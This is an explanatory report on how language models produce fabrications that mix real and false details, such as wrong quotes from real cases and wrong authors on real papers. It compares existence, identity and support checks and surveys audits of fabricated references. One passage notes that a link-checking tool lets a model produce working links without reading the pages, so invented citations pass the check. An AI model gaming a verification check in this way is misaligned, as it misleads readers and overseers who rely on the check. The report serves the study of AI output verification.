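# AI fabrications that mix real and false details, and how to check for them

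## False claims about real papers, cases and functions

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes invent things that do not exist, such as a research paper. They also make false claims about things that do exist. They may report a finding that a real paper does not contain, quote words that no judge wrote in a real court case, or use an argument that a real software function does not accept. Errors about real things are harder to catch, because a reader who looks up the paper, case or function will find it.

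*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard test set) for false claims in long conversations, includes an example about SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. A model described SimpleQA as a collection of challenging, fact-seeking questions on diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge". It correctly cited *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA. Most of the description is also right. The questions are challenging because, for each one, at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models had to be wrong. They cover science and technology (858 questions), politics (709), art (550) and many other topics.

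Only the last item is false. Wei and colleagues required answers that would not change over time. For example, they ruled out asking who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, because a new season could change the answer, and had the question name a season instead. A second person then checked that each answer would stay the same, and the team dropped questions that failed. "Time-sensitive" ordinarily means liable to go out of date, so the description is wrong even though about a third of the answers are dates and SimpleQA does test knowledge about time. Wei and colleagues name a different benchmark, FreshQA, as the one for fast-changing knowledge. The description would have been true of FreshQA, but we can't tell from the sentence whether the model mixed up the two.

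### Entity, relation and attribute

The sentence about SimpleQA makes several claims, and it is better to check them one by one. An atomic claim is a single short statement taken from a longer text so that someone can check it alone. Each can be written as a triple (*e*, *r*, *a*), where *e* is the entity the claim is about, *a* is the attribute the claim gives it, and *r* is the relation that joins the two. For example, (SimpleQA, covers, diverse topics) is true, but (SimpleQA, covers, time-sensitive knowledge) is false, even though SimpleQA is real.

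A claim is a **wholesale fabrication** when *e* does not exist, and a **mixed fabrication** when *e* exists but does not have relation *r* to *a*. The software examples below come from Fan and colleagues, and the Obama example comes from the labelling instructions in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025).

| Entity | Relation | Attribute | What fails | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
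| SimpleQA | covers | time-sensitive knowledge | attribute | mixed |
| `json.loads`, a Python function for reading data | accepts | an argument named `ignore_comments` | attribute | mixed |
| Barack Obama | is the wife of | Michelle Obama | relation | mixed |
| `pandas-pro`, a supposed Python package | has | a version 9.4.1 | entity | wholesale |

One document can contain both mixed fabrications, such as invented quotations from real cases, and wholesale ones, such as invented cases. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, a lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve the briefs. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated and that some of the cases did not exist, according to a summary from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). The opinion, reproduced by APTA (2025), describes quotations attributed to published cases that "do not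 appear in those cases or anywhere else". Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, codes the two kinds separately. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made lawyers' use of ChatGPT notorious, lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

The definitions need two conventions, one of which covers named things that are part of other named things. For example, a call to `pandas.read_jsonl` names a real library, pandas, but a function that doesn't exist in it. The error is mixed if we classify it by the library and wholesale if we classify it by the function. We classify by the most specific thing named, so this call is a wholesale fabrication and the bad argument to `json.loads` is a mixed one.

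The other convention is for references. A reference attributes a title, a list of authors, a venue, a year and perhaps an identifier to a single work. A workable rule is to call an invented reference mixed if its real parts lead a searcher to one particular work, and wholesale if they don't. Containing something real isn't enough, because almost any invented reference does, if only the name of a journal. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes a reference whose listed authors did write a paper together in 2020, but whose title, volume, issue and page numbers are all wrong. That reference is mixed because the names lead to the 2020 paper. A reference to "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an invented article and a dead link is wholesale because it doesn't lead to any real work. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, uses "chimeric reference" for a record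 whose elements are each plausible and partly come from real publications, but which together describe a publication that does not exist. A chimeric reference is a mixed fabrication if one real work is recognisable in it.

Other papers classify these errors differently. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has a similar-looking pair of categories, "Fabricated Entity" and "Fictional Attribution", but reserves the second for claims about real entities that no reliable source can confirm or refute. The SimpleQA claim is easy to refute by opening the paper, so in that scheme it would be a contradiction of fact. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024), an "entity error" is any wrong name that a single substitution would correct. "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" counts as one, though in the terms above the tower is the entity and Berlin the false attribute.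 As that classification shows, an editor can often correct a mixed fabrication by changing a phrase, but has to delete a claim about an invented thing.

### Hallucination, confabulation and intent

These errors are usually called *hallucinations*, but the word has no agreed meaning. Wei and colleagues apply it to false outputs and to answers without supporting evidence. Fan and colleagues apply it to outputs that neither the model's training nor the documents it was given support. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, restrict it to wrong answers given with confidence. They found that only 35% of papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". The main problem for this report is that the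 word covers both invented papers and misdescribed real ones, so a single hallucination rate may not show which of the two a model produces.

The term *confabulation* comes from clinical psychology, where the cases closely resemble fabrications that mix real and false details. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a patient with memory loss after frontal brain damage. Henry correctly reports that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been 30 years. When asked how he came to have four children in four months, he says they were adopted, which is also false. He adds false details to a real marriage and real children. According to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, most confabulations are plausible enough that an observer who does not know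 the patient's real situation cannot spot them. One patient waiting for a brain scan told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who needed to be admitted. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

Henry is sincere. Bortolotti makes this part of the concept: people who know that their story is untrue are lying, and liars do not confabulate. The definition of mixed fabrication takes no position either way. It compares a claim with the thing the claim is about, and a lawyer's deliberate misquotation, a student's careless one and a model's all come out the same. This matters because the word "fabrication" suggests a plan, and some writers lean into the suggestion. *Compound Deception*, for instance, describes the blending of true and false details as "strategic". A faulty reference cannot show that. Evidence of strategy would have to come from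 the process that produced the reference. (Kim and colleagues use *confabulation* in yet another sense, for a confident error that persists however one rephrases the question.)

A *verifier* is any person, program or model that judges whether an output is correct. *Scalable oversight* covers methods for using limited human effort to judge AI work that is too large or too difficult to check in full. Careful checking is slow. Fan and colleagues recruited two postgraduates, who took around ten hours to check some 120 atomic claims from ten answers. Anyone with thousands of answers to check has to leave most of the work to programs or other models. The easiest thing for these to check is whether the cited paper, case or function exists, and a mixed fabrication passes that test by definition.

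### Neighbouring errors

A typing error garbles the right value without replacing it with another, so "Measurring" in a title misleads nobody. Wrong numbers are harder to classify, because a year that is off by one may be a typing error, an invention, or a confusion between a preprint and its published version. Tay, a university librarian, does not count a slightly wrong year as a fabricated reference, because the error usually comes from the database the tool copied it from. That seems the right default when only one digit is wrong. *CiteAudit* (2026) also distinguishes formatting errors and incomplete references from hallucinated ones. Fan and colleagues are stricter, and instruct their automated judge for legal citations to fail a citation for any wrong detail and not to correct typos silently.

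If a model names the partner Meredith had three seasons ago, its answer is outdated but was once true. Fan and colleagues distinguish such outdated information from hallucination, and the same distinction applies to an argument that a software function accepted in an earlier version. But if the model dates its claim, for example with "as of this season", the old answer is plainly false.

A claim counts as a mixed fabrication only if no competent reading of the source supports it. Two lawyers may read the same judgment in full and disagree about what it decided, and a model that gives either interpretation has not fabricated anything. The two postgraduates who worked on claims about research papers also disagreed, on about one claim in thirteen, about whether the source supported it.

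A summary can mislead without fabricating anything. Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. A summary giving only those two figures would be accurate, and most readers would conclude that GPT-4o was the more dependable model. But GPT-4o almost never declined to answer and got 60.8% of the questions wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% and got 36.1% wrong. Checking each figure against the paper would not reveal the omission, so a checker also has to compare the summary as a whole with the paper.

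### Hard cases

**A real paper cited with one wrong co-author** is a mixed fabrication, because the paper exists but that person did not write it. Researchers who count bad references disagree about whether to include so small an error. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) classes a reference as hallucinated if a single field is wrong, though it accepts initials and "et al.". *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) requires a substantial mismatch in the author list. İlter classes a changed author name on an identifiable work as a metadata error. *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work* (Shmatko and Esau) describes a commercial checker that can pass a reference as real "with minor issues" if the title and identifier match and the authors partly match. The same reference therefore raises the count in some studies but not in others, so their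 rates can't be compared without reading the rules each one used.

A reference that only leaves out a co-author does not count as a fabrication here. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, do not treat an incomplete reference as hallucinated if the remaining details are correct and a reader can still identify the work. People often leave out names too, and the omission credits nobody with work they did not do, though one could object that a list without "et al." implies that it is complete.

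**A correct finding credited to the wrong paper** also counts as mixed, and it shows why the triple has to include the source. "Drug X lowers blood pressure" may be true while "paper P found that drug X lowers blood pressure" is false, and a verifier that tests only the medical fact will approve both. Tay describes how this can happen in tools that retrieve papers before they answer, when the model cites one retrieved paper for a sentence whose content came from another. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction for the fields of a reference, labelling a value "substituted" if it belongs to a different real paper and "fabricated" if it has no source. Both yield a false record of a real work, so both count as mixed. The wording of the relation can matter, because if P is a review that repeats the result, "P reports" is true and only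 "P found" is false.

**A correlation reported as a cause.** Suppose a study finds that people who drink more coffee live longer, and a model summarizes it as showing that coffee prolongs life. The study and both variables are real, but the reported relation between the variables is wrong. This counts as a fabrication for the same reason that Tay lists papers "cited for a stronger claim" among the references that fail to support their sentence. It could arguably be called faulty reasoning instead, and Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors from hallucination. The classification depends on whose conclusion the text presents. If the model reports the correlation accurately and then adds, as its own inference, that coffee probably prolongs life, the inference may be weak but the account of the study is sound. If the researchers themselves claimed a cause from a correlation, an accurate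 report of that claim is not a fabrication, however poor the study.

**A genuine quotation whose context reverses its meaning.** The SimpleQA paper contains the words "could change as new seasons are produced". Someone could quote them accurately, with the right citation, as evidence that SimpleQA includes questions with changing answers. In the paper, they are part of an explanation of why a question was unacceptable. The passage would be a mixed fabrication because the words are real but the claim that the paper supports the point is false. If the writer had quoted the words without drawing a conclusion, the result would be misleading but true, and so not a mixed fabrication. A text search would have exposed the invented quotations in *Noland*, but it would confirm this one. Only the surrounding sentences show the reversal.

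## What a check for existence can and cannot show

A verifier can check a cited claim at four levels. An **existence check** tests whether the named thing can be found, for example, whether the link opens, a database lists the title, or the software library contains the function. An **identity check** tests whether the thing found is the one described, with the title, authors, date and identifier all belonging to the same work. A **support check** tests whether that thing has the attribute the claim gives it. A **composition check** tests whether individually supported statements also support the overall account built from them.

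| Check | What it compares | A false claim that passes it and fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | a name or link with an index, an archive or a library | a working link to the Self-Refine paper, under invented authors |
| Identity | the whole reference with the record of the work | a correct reference to the SimpleQA paper, cited for "time-sensitive knowledge" |
| Support | one claim with the text of its source | two correct SimpleQA scores, offered as proof that GPT-4o was the more dependable model |
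| Composition | the whole account with what the sources say together | (no further check) |

The Self-Refine reference comes from İlter's audit of 50 survey papers. It had the correct identifier for the 2023 paper on Self-Refine, a method in which a model revises its own answers, so anyone who followed the link would have reached a real work. But the author list was made up, and the title included the extra words "with GPT-4". A claim can also pass all four checks and still be false if it accurately reports a mistaken source.

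### What the checks cost

*HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a program that looks up each title in a paper's reference list in three databases of papers. It accepts a title that is at least 90% similar to one in the databases. On a laptop with no internet connection, it took about 0.14 seconds per citation, mostly to read the PDF. The program doesn't check author names because references abbreviate them in too many ways, so it accepts a real title with invented authors.

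An identity check has to find the nearest real work and then compare it with the reference field by field. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) searches several scholarly databases in turn, falls back on a web search, and uses a language model to score the match from 0 to 10. The search alone took 8.7 seconds per citation on average, about 60 times as long as the title lookup. A second model reviews suspicious matches and is told that "A matching URL or ArXiv ID does not make a citation correct".

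To check support, a person or a tool has to read the source. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, built a tool that downloads each cited paper, looks for the relevant passage and gives a verdict. It took a median of 634 seconds per manuscript. A typical manuscript had about 60 claims, so each claim took roughly ten seconds, little more than CiteCheck's search. The two postgraduates who checked claims for Fan and colleagues took about five minutes a claim. Access and accuracy are bigger problems for the tool than speed. It could get the full text of only 57.6% of 992 references, and of 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy anywhere. On eight manuscripts, its verdicts agreed with a human annotator's 71% of the time.

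Support also comes in degrees. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) distinguishes between sources unrelated to a claim, those that contradict it, and those that give it some support but not enough. A verifier who wants a yes-or-no answer has to decide how to classify partly supported claims.

Unlike an existence check, a check of how claims fit together takes more work per claim as claims are added, because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of claims. Ten statements make 45 pairs, and a misleading account may depend on three or four statements together, or on one that the writer left out.

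### Why mixed fabrications pass

The argument that an existence check cannot catch a mixed fabrication has four premises:

1. An existence check tests whether a name picks something out.
2. In a mixed fabrication, the name does pick something out.
3. The falsehood lies in the link between that thing and the attribute.
4. Testing the parts one at a time does not test the link.

It follows that a mixed fabrication passes every existence check, however complete the database behind it.

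Real tools are less reliable than the ideal check in this argument. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five on documents with hallucinated citations. Errors in reading the reference lists, gaps in the databases and inconsistent results all limited their performance. Fixing these faults would make the tools better at checking existence, but it would not help with mixed fabrications. For example, a perfect lookup would find `json.loads` in Python's library even if a model had invented the arguments it gave the function.

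Whether a reference counts as naming a real paper depends partly on how closely its details must match that paper's. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if no matching paper turns up, or if a similar paper turns up but at least two key attributes, such as the authors and the venue, are wrong. Under that rule, a reference with only one wrong key attribute still names a real paper. A stricter rule would fail some references that mix real and false details, but it would not catch a false claim attached to a fully correct reference.

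Checking that more of a claim's parts exist does not solve the problem. In the earlier example "Barack Obama is the wife of Michelle Obama", both people exist, and so does a marriage between them, but the claim is false. In the notation of the previous section, showing that *e* and *a* both exist does not show that *e* has relation *r* to *a*. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives a less obvious case: the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A verifier could confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation. A verifier can test that link too, but doing so is a support check.

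### The error rate among claims that pass

How much an existence check helps depends on what kind of errors a model makes. Let *H* be the share of all claims that are false, and *r* the share whose reference fails the check. Suppose that the check catches every failed reference and rejects no real one, and that every claim with a failed reference counts as false. Then a share 1 − *r* of the claims pass, and *H* − *r* are false claims that pass, so the error rate among the claims that pass is

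(*H* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

Suppose that of 1,000 citations, 50 lead to nothing, 200 lead to real sources that do not support the claim, and 750 are sound. Before the check, 250 are bad, so *H* is 25% and *r* is 5%. The check removes the 50 that lead to nothing, but 200 of the remaining 950 are still bad, so the error rate falls only from 25% to 21%. Someone who relied on the remaining citations because all of them were real would be wrong about one time in five.

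If the proportions were reversed, with 200 citations to sources that don't exist and 50 to real sources that don't support the claim, the same check would lower the error rate from 25% to about 6%. The overall error rate therefore doesn't show whether an existence check is worth running. The check also becomes less useful as models get better at naming real sources. If only 10 citations were to nonexistent sources and 200 still misdescribed real ones, 99% of citations would pass, and the check would lower the error rate only from 21% to just over 20%.

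Published figures need care before they go into this formula. Fan and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated whenever its reference fails, as the formula requires, but a reference passes their test only if it matches exactly. Their automated judge once failed a citation of a real article because it gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. Their *r* therefore includes identity errors, and using it in the formula would overstate what an existence check alone achieves.

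A check for existence can also flag real citations by mistake. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the citations in the 50 surveys could not be traced, but withdrew the figure in November. The program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the text that followed. None of the 939 citations it had flagged was a fabrication, and a new audit using the papers' source files put the true rate at 0.14%. Suppose a checker wrongly rejected 17% of the 950 real citations in the example, at random. It would reject about 128 sound citations and 34 unsupported ones, and 21% of the rest would still be unsupported.

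### Passing as a sign of care

A real source is some evidence of care, because a person who cites the right page of a real book has probably held the book and may well have read the page. In the example, though, passing the check only slightly raises the odds that a citation is sound, from 3:1 to 3.75:1, because all 750 sound citations pass but so do 200 of the 250 bad ones.

A working link is even weaker evidence that a citation is accurate when the model can run the check itself. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave three models a tool that requests each cited web page. If the page is missing, the tool looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, and treats a link with no copy as probably invented. With the tool, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to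 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This helps readers who want to follow the links, but the tool doesn't compare the page with the claim, so a model can use it to produce working links without reading the pages. A model that replaces a dead link with a live page on the same topic may even turn an error that the check would have caught into one that passes.

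A link can work even when the cited page doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a research agent in *Cited but Not Verified*. Every link worked, but fewer than half of the claims passed a comparison with the cited page. In the formula, *r* was zero, so an existence check would have removed nothing.

A failed check can be more informative than a passed one. Of the 13 fabricated references that İlter confirmed, 11 were in just two of the 50 surveys, and those two also had many other faulty references. One invented reference is therefore a good reason to read the rest of a document closely. Dead links are a poorer guide to carelessness, because pages disappear. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had retrieved real pages from an outdated index.

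### Adding an identity check

An identity check can catch many of the errors in a reference that an existence check misses. Khajavi and colleagues tested CiteCheck on physics references, including some that they had GPT-4o-mini corrupt. CiteCheck's F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 98.3 out of 100 on wholly invented references and 81.7 on real ones with altered details. The altered ones are harder to catch because a changed initial or year can look like an ordinary variation in style.

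Those errors were artificial, and the evidence from real ones is mixed. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports a test on references that experts had confirmed were fabricated, and concludes that the author list is the decisive field. Its tool labelled 66 as likely hallucinations and 28 as partial matches, and missed six in which several kinds of error overlapped. İlter had much less success with an automated comparison of author names, which flagged only two of the nine chimeric references (those that recombine details of real publications). For five of the nine, the altered title no longer led to the real paper, so the program had no author list to compare. It also flagged dozens of sound references. Of the 67 whose title matched a real publication but whose authors did not, only four were fabrications.

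The two results are compatible. Comparing authors works well once the program has found the right paper, but a fabricated reference may not lead it to that paper. If the search returns the wrong paper, a mismatch shows only that the two papers differ. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) notes that its own "major error" label may mean that the program compared the reference with the wrong paper.

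Even a perfect identity check would leave most of the bad citations in the 1,000-citation example. If the 200 unsupportive sources all have accurate references, the check removes none of them, and the error rate stays at 21%. Perhaps writers and models that misreport a source also tend to get its details wrong. If a tenth of the 200 had a wrong author or year and all the sound citations were accurate, the check would remove 20 more, leaving 180 bad citations in 930, or 19%. The SimpleQA claim would still be among the 180, because its reference is correct in every field.

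### Fact-checkers that search the web

The most serious objection is that automated fact-checkers already look deeper than existence or identity. The best known is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which dates from 2024. Fan and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that most work on checking long answers still used it. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and drops those it considers not worth checking.
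2. For each claim, the model writes a Google query, based on the claim and on any results it already has.
3. A search service returns snippets, the short extracts that appear under each search result.
4. After five searches, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

The objection is correct that SAFE does more than look up names, since it checks whether search results support a claim. Fan and colleagues accept that it works well for the kind of facts found in an encyclopedia. Its weakness is that it never opens the pages in its search results. It also checks claims against the web in general, so it can mark a correct finding as supported even when the answer attributes it to the wrong paper, unless the atomic claim includes the paper's name.

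A search snippet can seem to confirm a false detail because the query is taken from the claim, and the search engine tends to return passages that contain the same words. The snippet may then show the entity and the attribute close together without the words that relate them. Suppose a search for the false claim that SimpleQA has questions whose answers change returned the fragment "SimpleQA, FreshQA and other tests of factual and time-sensitive knowledge". The fragment would look like confirmation, even if the next sentence explained that only FreshQA has such questions. It would show only that the entity and the attribute are mentioned together, which is only slightly more than an existence check would show.

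Snippets can also lead a checker to reject true claims, and these errors are better documented. Fan and colleagues compared SAFE with their own judge, which reads full texts, on about 120 claims that two people had labelled. SAFE's verdicts on whether the source supported the claim matched the human labels in 81.8% of cases, and the full-text judge's matched in 87.9%, a difference of about seven claims. They traced half of the cases that only the full-text judge got right to missing context in the snippets, and the rest to differences in how strictly the judges interpreted the wording. In their example, SAFE rejected a true claim about leptoquarks, a kind of hypothetical particle, because the snippets described the cited review only in general terms. They warn that ambiguous snippets can also lead SAFE to accept false claims, but they don't report how often this happens.

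A stricter rule for reading search snippets accepts fewer false claims but rejects more true ones. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims by GPT-4 against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted under 3%. For 40%, some part of the claim had no evidence either way, often because no snippet connected its parts. They saw the same problem in a separate set of 80 claims by GPT-4o that their automatic verifier had judged. The verifier had rejected the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, because no result mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. Accepting whatever the snippets do not contradict would let nearly everything pass, including false details about real things, but demanding support for every part would also reject many true claims. *ElementCheck* (2026), which also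 judges claims from Google results, uses the strict rule. If the results cannot verify one part of a claim, it labels the whole claim as lacking enough evidence.

Reading the full source reduces this dilemma but doesn't remove it. In *Give Me More Details* (2023), annotators found enough information to verify a claim in only 46% of search snippets, whereas full documents were enough for 82% of claims. Full documents also contain far more irrelevant text, which some tools avoid by reading only a summary. *ScientistOne* (2026), which describes an automated research system, has a language model judge each cited claim against the cited paper's abstract. An abstract is more reliable than a search snippet, but the sample sizes, exceptions and secondary results that a model may get wrong are usually only in the body of the paper, where they are harder to find. The model behind RefVerifier found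 the right passage for 98% of claims when it searched only an abstract, and for 68% when it searched the whole paper.

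## References with some real and some false details

A reference has half a dozen fields, so it can easily be partly right. Researchers who check published papers keep finding the same three combinations: a real title with the wrong authors, real authors with an invented title, and a working link or identifier that leads to a different paper.

While checking papers on computing education, Denny and colleagues found a reference that had a real title but the wrong authors. It cited *Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be*, a 2023 paper on AI code generation, with the correct conference and DOI (the permanent identifier a publisher registers for a paper). But it credited the work to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, three prominent researchers who did not write it. The DOI leads to the right paper, so a reader would find the error only by checking the author list.

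The same study found a reference that paired a real author with an invented title, "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", by "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly". No such paper exists, but Andrew Luxton-Reilly is real and is one of Denny's co-authors on the study. This reference is a wholesale fabrication because his name identifies a person but not a particular work. By contrast, "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", the mixed reference described earlier, names nine power engineers who had published a paper together.

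Some fabricated references include a working link to a different paper. *HalluCitation Matters* gives the example of "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback", supposedly by Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black. That paper doesn't exist, and the link opens one by Clark and others about CANINE, a language model. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* rates this kind of error "very hard" to detect, because a working link looks like confirmation. It may be for a hurried reader, but a program only has to compare the cited title with the linked paper's title.

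### What models produce on request

In the first studies of the problem, researchers asked a chatbot for references and counted how many existed. Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 invented between 18% and 55% of the references in literature reviews, according to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of up to 91.4% in a group of experiments from 2023 to 2025 that includes Bhattacharyya and colleagues' on medical content and Linardon and colleagues' on mental health research. These rates cover only invented references. Walters and Wilder also found serious errors in real references, and those errors need to be counted separately.

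*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations* provides such a count for newer models. It gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the title and first author of 931 real papers, and asked for each full reference in BibTeX, a format many researchers use for reference lists. Because the papers were real, only the details could be wrong. Of the 2,793 answers, 50.9% were right in every field.

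Most of the faults were missing fields, though. These made up 10.1% of all fields, while 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% were taken from another paper. At most about 23% of answers could contain an invented or taken value, and the share would be that high only if no answer had more than one. This limit is slightly too low, because the test accepted any author list with the right first surname. When the researchers required every surname to match, another 310 answers failed, and about 124 of those had extra or largely different authors. Most of the rest left out co-authors or formatted the names differently.

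The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers, compared with 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% to 41.4%.

Links from research agents have also improved, though the evidence is patchy. Rao and colleagues tested ten systems from 2025, again counting a dead link as invented if it had no archived copy. Between 3.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search) and 13.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research) of links counted as invented, and between 5.4% and 18.5% did not open. Some of the links counted as invented may have led to real pages that nobody archived.

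The two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search models. This difference should not be attributed to the longer process, because Gemini's agent produced nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models. In the later test of GPT-5.4 described above, every link worked.

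### How many fabricated references are mixed

Checking whether a reference exists is more useful if most fabricated references are entirely invented. Three studies have classified references in published papers by hand, and they found different proportions of entirely invented references among the fabricated ones.

*Compound Deception* covers 100 fabricated references in papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It classifies 66 as total fabrications, 27 as partly corrupted and 4 as having "hijacked" identifiers, which are valid but lead to unrelated papers. Two others contain unfilled placeholders, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname", and one has a plausible but invented title. By this count, only the partly corrupted references and those with hijacked identifiers, 31% of the total, mix real and false details.

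The true mixed share is probably higher. Each reference also has a secondary code, and for 29 of them this is a hijacked identifier, meaning one that leads to a real paper. Some of these 29 are among the 66 "total" fabrications, although that category's definition requires the identifier to be invented too. In the published counts, 50 of the 66 have a plausible title as their secondary fault, and at most seven of the other 16 can have a code other than hijacking. So between nine and 16 of the total fabrications had a hijacked identifier. As a rough correction, adding them brings the mixed share to between 40% and 47%.

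The paper emphasizes that all 100 references had more than one fault, but its method gave every reference a second code, so this result was almost inevitable. One person did all the coding in three days. The sample came from GPTZero, the company behind the commercial checker mentioned earlier. That checker flags only references it cannot verify, so the sample could not have included real papers cited for claims that do not appear in them.

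In computing education, a higher share of fabricated references mixed real and false details. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Seventeen attached false details to a real title, and 13 matched no publication. All 17 included false author names, and seven also listed at least one correct author. The search favoured this kind of error because half of it consisted of looking for real titles with mismatched authors.

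İlter classed nine of the 13 fabricated references in 50 survey papers as chimeric. One cites a real method, REPE, but gives the wrong title and conference and lists three people who did not write the paper. Two invented co-authors appear in more than one reference in the same survey, which İlter thinks is hard to explain as separate human errors. Because the samples are small and selective, the share of fabricated references that mix real and false details could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

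### Audits that look only at titles

Zhao and colleagues ran one of the largest audits, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. A program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large databases, matching 95.1% of the titles. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were not academic works, and a second attempt at reading the titles cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. A final search in Google Scholar reduced that share further.

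The remaining references were not all invented, because some real references had always failed to match. Zhao and colleagues treated the failure rate before 2023 as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Their estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 assumes that the trend continued to the end of the year. This method cannot identify which references are invented or prove that AI produced them, but papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more of them.

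Moderators and journals stopped few of these references. Non-existent references were 4.5 times as common in manuscripts that arXiv rejected as in those it accepted, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of these references still passed moderation. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, where 85.3% of the non-existent references remained.

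The audit compares only titles, so it would count the invented Luxton-Reilly title as fabricated but accept *Programming Is Hard* with its three wrong authors. Citing an earlier estimate, Zhao and colleagues regard real titles with wrong details as a relatively minor problem, but the 17 out of 30 in computing education suggest otherwise, at least for one field. Their data also show that invented titles often carry real names. The listed authors were only 22.2% less likely than usual to match an existing researcher, and those who did match had published 68.8% more than authors listed on comparable real references.

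In a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues started from identifiers instead. As CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains, they compared each of 97.1 million references from PubMed Central with the record under its identifier. If the two disagreed, they searched four databases for the title. They called a reference fabricated if they could not find the title anywhere, and an error if the title existed under another identifier. They found 4,046 fabricated references. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

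By this method, each of the 4,046 had an identifier that belonged to something else. In a comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one reader argues that publishers and archives add many identifiers using matching programs, which can attach a real number to an invented title. If that is right, some "hijacked" identifiers come from publishers and archives rather than from a model.

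The two audits give very different rates for the same archive. Topaz and colleagues found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, or roughly one in 7,600 of the references they checked. Zhao and colleagues estimated one in 370 for August 2025, about 20 times the rate. One likely reason is that the *Lancet* audit left out the 23% of references without a usable identifier, and an invented paper has no identifier of its own. *Practical Neurology* adds that the validation measured what share of the flags were correct (91%) but not how many fabrications the program missed.

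None of the larger audits would count a real title under the wrong authors:

| Audit | Coverage | Counts a real title with wrong authors? | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references, four archives | no | about 146,932 in 2025 (estimate) |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million references, biomedicine | no | 4,046 |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | 17,842 papers on language processing | no | 20 affected papers in 2024, 275 in 2025 |
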